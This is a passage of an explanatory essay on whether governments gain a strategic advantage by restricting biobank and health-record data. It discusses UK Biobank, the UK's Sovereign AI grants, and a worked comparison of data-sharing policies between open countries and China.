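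The patterns the model learned from British volunteers therefore largely held for Danes as well. This is good for patients but makes an exclusive advantage harder for a government to keep. Another country could use a copy of the trained model without access to British records, or train a model on data from its own population. Danish registries cover far more people than UK Biobank, and other countries have large insurance databases.

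How much a rival would lose by having less data depends on how quickly models improve as data grow. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the prediction error of language models was roughly proportional to:

D^(−0.095)

Here D is the amount of training data. Halving the data raises the error by about 7%, and multiplying the data by ten lowers the error by about 20%. If medical models behaved similarly, a country with half as many records would be only slightly behind, and better engineers could easily make up the difference. The exponent for medical records may well be different. The formula also covers only more data of the same kind. A country that had measured something nobody else had, such as proteins in blood taken 15 years before a diagnosis, might have a larger advantage.

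Some developers have exclusive medical data. In 2025 the American records company Epic, working with Microsoft and others, described models trained on the histories of 118 million patients. On 78 medical tasks, the models generally matched or beat models built for each task. They became more accurate as they grew and were trained on more data, which supports the claim that size helps. But the data came from a company's network of hospitals, in a country without a central health record, so no government had to concentrate them. In England, researchers had begun training a model called Foresight on a central collection of 57 million people's records, but the health service paused the work in June 2025 after GPs' leaders objected that nobody had consulted them.

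No biomedical model from 2026 seems to have gained a clear lead from data that a government kept from other countries. Nightingale AI, one of the year's most ambitious projects, will instead combine large health datasets from Britain, the European Union and the United States, according to Silverman's *Health model Nightingale AI powers ahead with new supercomputer time and data*. Imperial College London leads the project, and the British government has given Nightingale a million hours of processor time on a supercomputer in Bristol.

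### Britain's award for UK Biobank samples

That computing time came from Sovereign AI, a £500 million government unit that backs British AI companies in fields it considers critical to national security. The UK government says the country must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". The unit can invest up to £20 million in a company and also helps to create datasets, according to HTN's *500 million fund launched to back early stage AI companies* (2026). It would probably be the British programme most likely to treat biobank data as a national weapon.

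In October 2026, Sovereign AI granted £1.57 million to IMU Biosciences, a British company, to profile immune cells in 80,000 UK Biobank samples. EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026) reports that the award comes from the unit's Strategic Assets Programme and that IMU expects over 100 million measurements from each sample. The partners haven't said how many participants the samples come from. The grant works out at about £20 a sample, so most of the funding probably comes from elsewhere. The state-owned British Business Bank had already put £5 million into IMU.

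Despite its name, the programme will let approved researchers in any country apply for the data, which IMU will return to UK Biobank over time. Two American companies are supplying the main machines. One of them, Ultima Genomics (2026), describes the result as a foundational dataset for AI. The partners hope eventually to cover all 500,000 participants, according to pharmaphorum.

Britain could still benefit more than other countries. IMU will learn how to do this work at a scale few companies have attempted, and it can combine what it learns with its own large collection of immune data. These advantages in skill and timing will remain when others get the data. Sovereign AI made a similar choice with its first £8 million, which went to OpenBind, a consortium that measures how drug molecules attach to proteins and plans to release its results openly. Global Relay's *UK investing in “strategic”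 AI capabilities* reports that the consortium will work at the Diamond Light Source, a research facility in Oxfordshire, which will keep much of the spending and expertise in the country even though others will be able to use the data.

### Whether the holder gains and rivals fall behind

The strategic argument is right that data speed up discovery, at least until samples become very large. Its claim that the country holding the data gains most is much more doubtful, given that Britain's drug industry has lost ground while its biobank has flourished.

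Advocates could reply with Rozo's explanation that China often takes basic research from the United States and spends heavily on turning it into products. From 2000 to 2019, about 80% of China's research and development spending went to this kind of development work, compared with 62% in the United States. An open country may therefore pay for discoveries that a rival profits from. This is a serious complaint, but it suggests that the profits go to whoever develops the products rather than whoever holds the data. A government that accepted it would do better to spend more on trials and manufacturing than to restrict access to its databases.

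The weakest premise is that rivals can't find a substitute. A scientist who loses access to an American database may be able to use UK Biobank, FinnGen's published results or, as some in China already do, data from a colleague in a third country. Advocates can answer that a substitute may be worse or arrive late, and that delaying a rival by even a few years is valuable. That argument is reasonable for records of long-term illness, such as the American cancer statistics, but less convincing for genetic associations, which researchers routinely publish for anyone to use.

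Nye and Sun argue that narrow measures, such as blacklisting particular companies, can't correct the imbalance. They are probably right, since such measures don't affect published results. A ban on publishing would address this, but it would mainly hurt the United States and its allies.

### What each side would lose

A simple example shows who would lose from different policies. Suppose that five open countries have genetic data on 500,000 people each, and that China has data on another 500,000 but shares nothing. The table shows how many people's data each side could use to search for disease genes:

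| Policy of the open countries | Each open country | China |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results and let China use the records | 2.5 million | 3 million |
| Publish results but keep the records from China | 2.5 million | 3 million |
| Share results only with one another | 2.5 million | 500,000 |
| Share nothing | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The smallest effect a study can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of its sample size. When the open countries publish their results and China doesn't, China can detect effects about 9% smaller than they can. This advantage is unfair but not large. Withholding records from China doesn't reduce it, because this kind of search needs only summary statistics. American policy is closest to this row of the table.

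China would lose a great deal if the open countries shared results only among themselves. The smallest effect it could detect would be about 2.4 times as large as before. But every journal, company and university in the five countries, along with tens of thousands of scientists, would have to keep the results secret for years, and some of those scientists move between countries. Patents would reveal some of the findings anyway. If the open countries also withheld data from one another, each would lose almost as much as China.

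The example leaves out research that needs individual records, such as training a model like Delphi-2M or studying how patients respond to a drug. Withholding these records does limit China to its own data for such research, but it also deprives the open countries of discoveries that Chinese scientists would have made and published. Fudan University's work on predicting dementia from blood proteins used UK Biobank data, and doctors in both Britain and China can read it.

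Tamboli considers the public health case for sharing naive. The United States already relies on China for many medicines, and in a war it would depend on its enemy for them. China also refused to give the World Health Organization information it wanted about the origins of COVID-19, which suggests it would not be a reliable partner. Both points are reasons to be wary of China, but neither is a strong reason to withhold genetic data. A country that can't make its own antibiotics needs factories and stockpiles, and Tamboli separately recommends spending more on manufacturing. China's secrecy about COVID-19 is a reason not to count on getting anything in return, but countries that share data could gain from what Chinese scientists publish even if China never shared its own records.

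Governments can reduce the risk of blackmail and surveillance by checking what leaves their research platforms and applying stricter rules to data on soldiers and officials. These measures have fewer drawbacks than banning whole countries. Governments could also offer China access to their data in exchange for access to Chinese data, starting with the Kadoorie genotypes that few outsiders can use. China might refuse, but the open countries would have lost little by asking and would then have a better argument on grounds of fairness.
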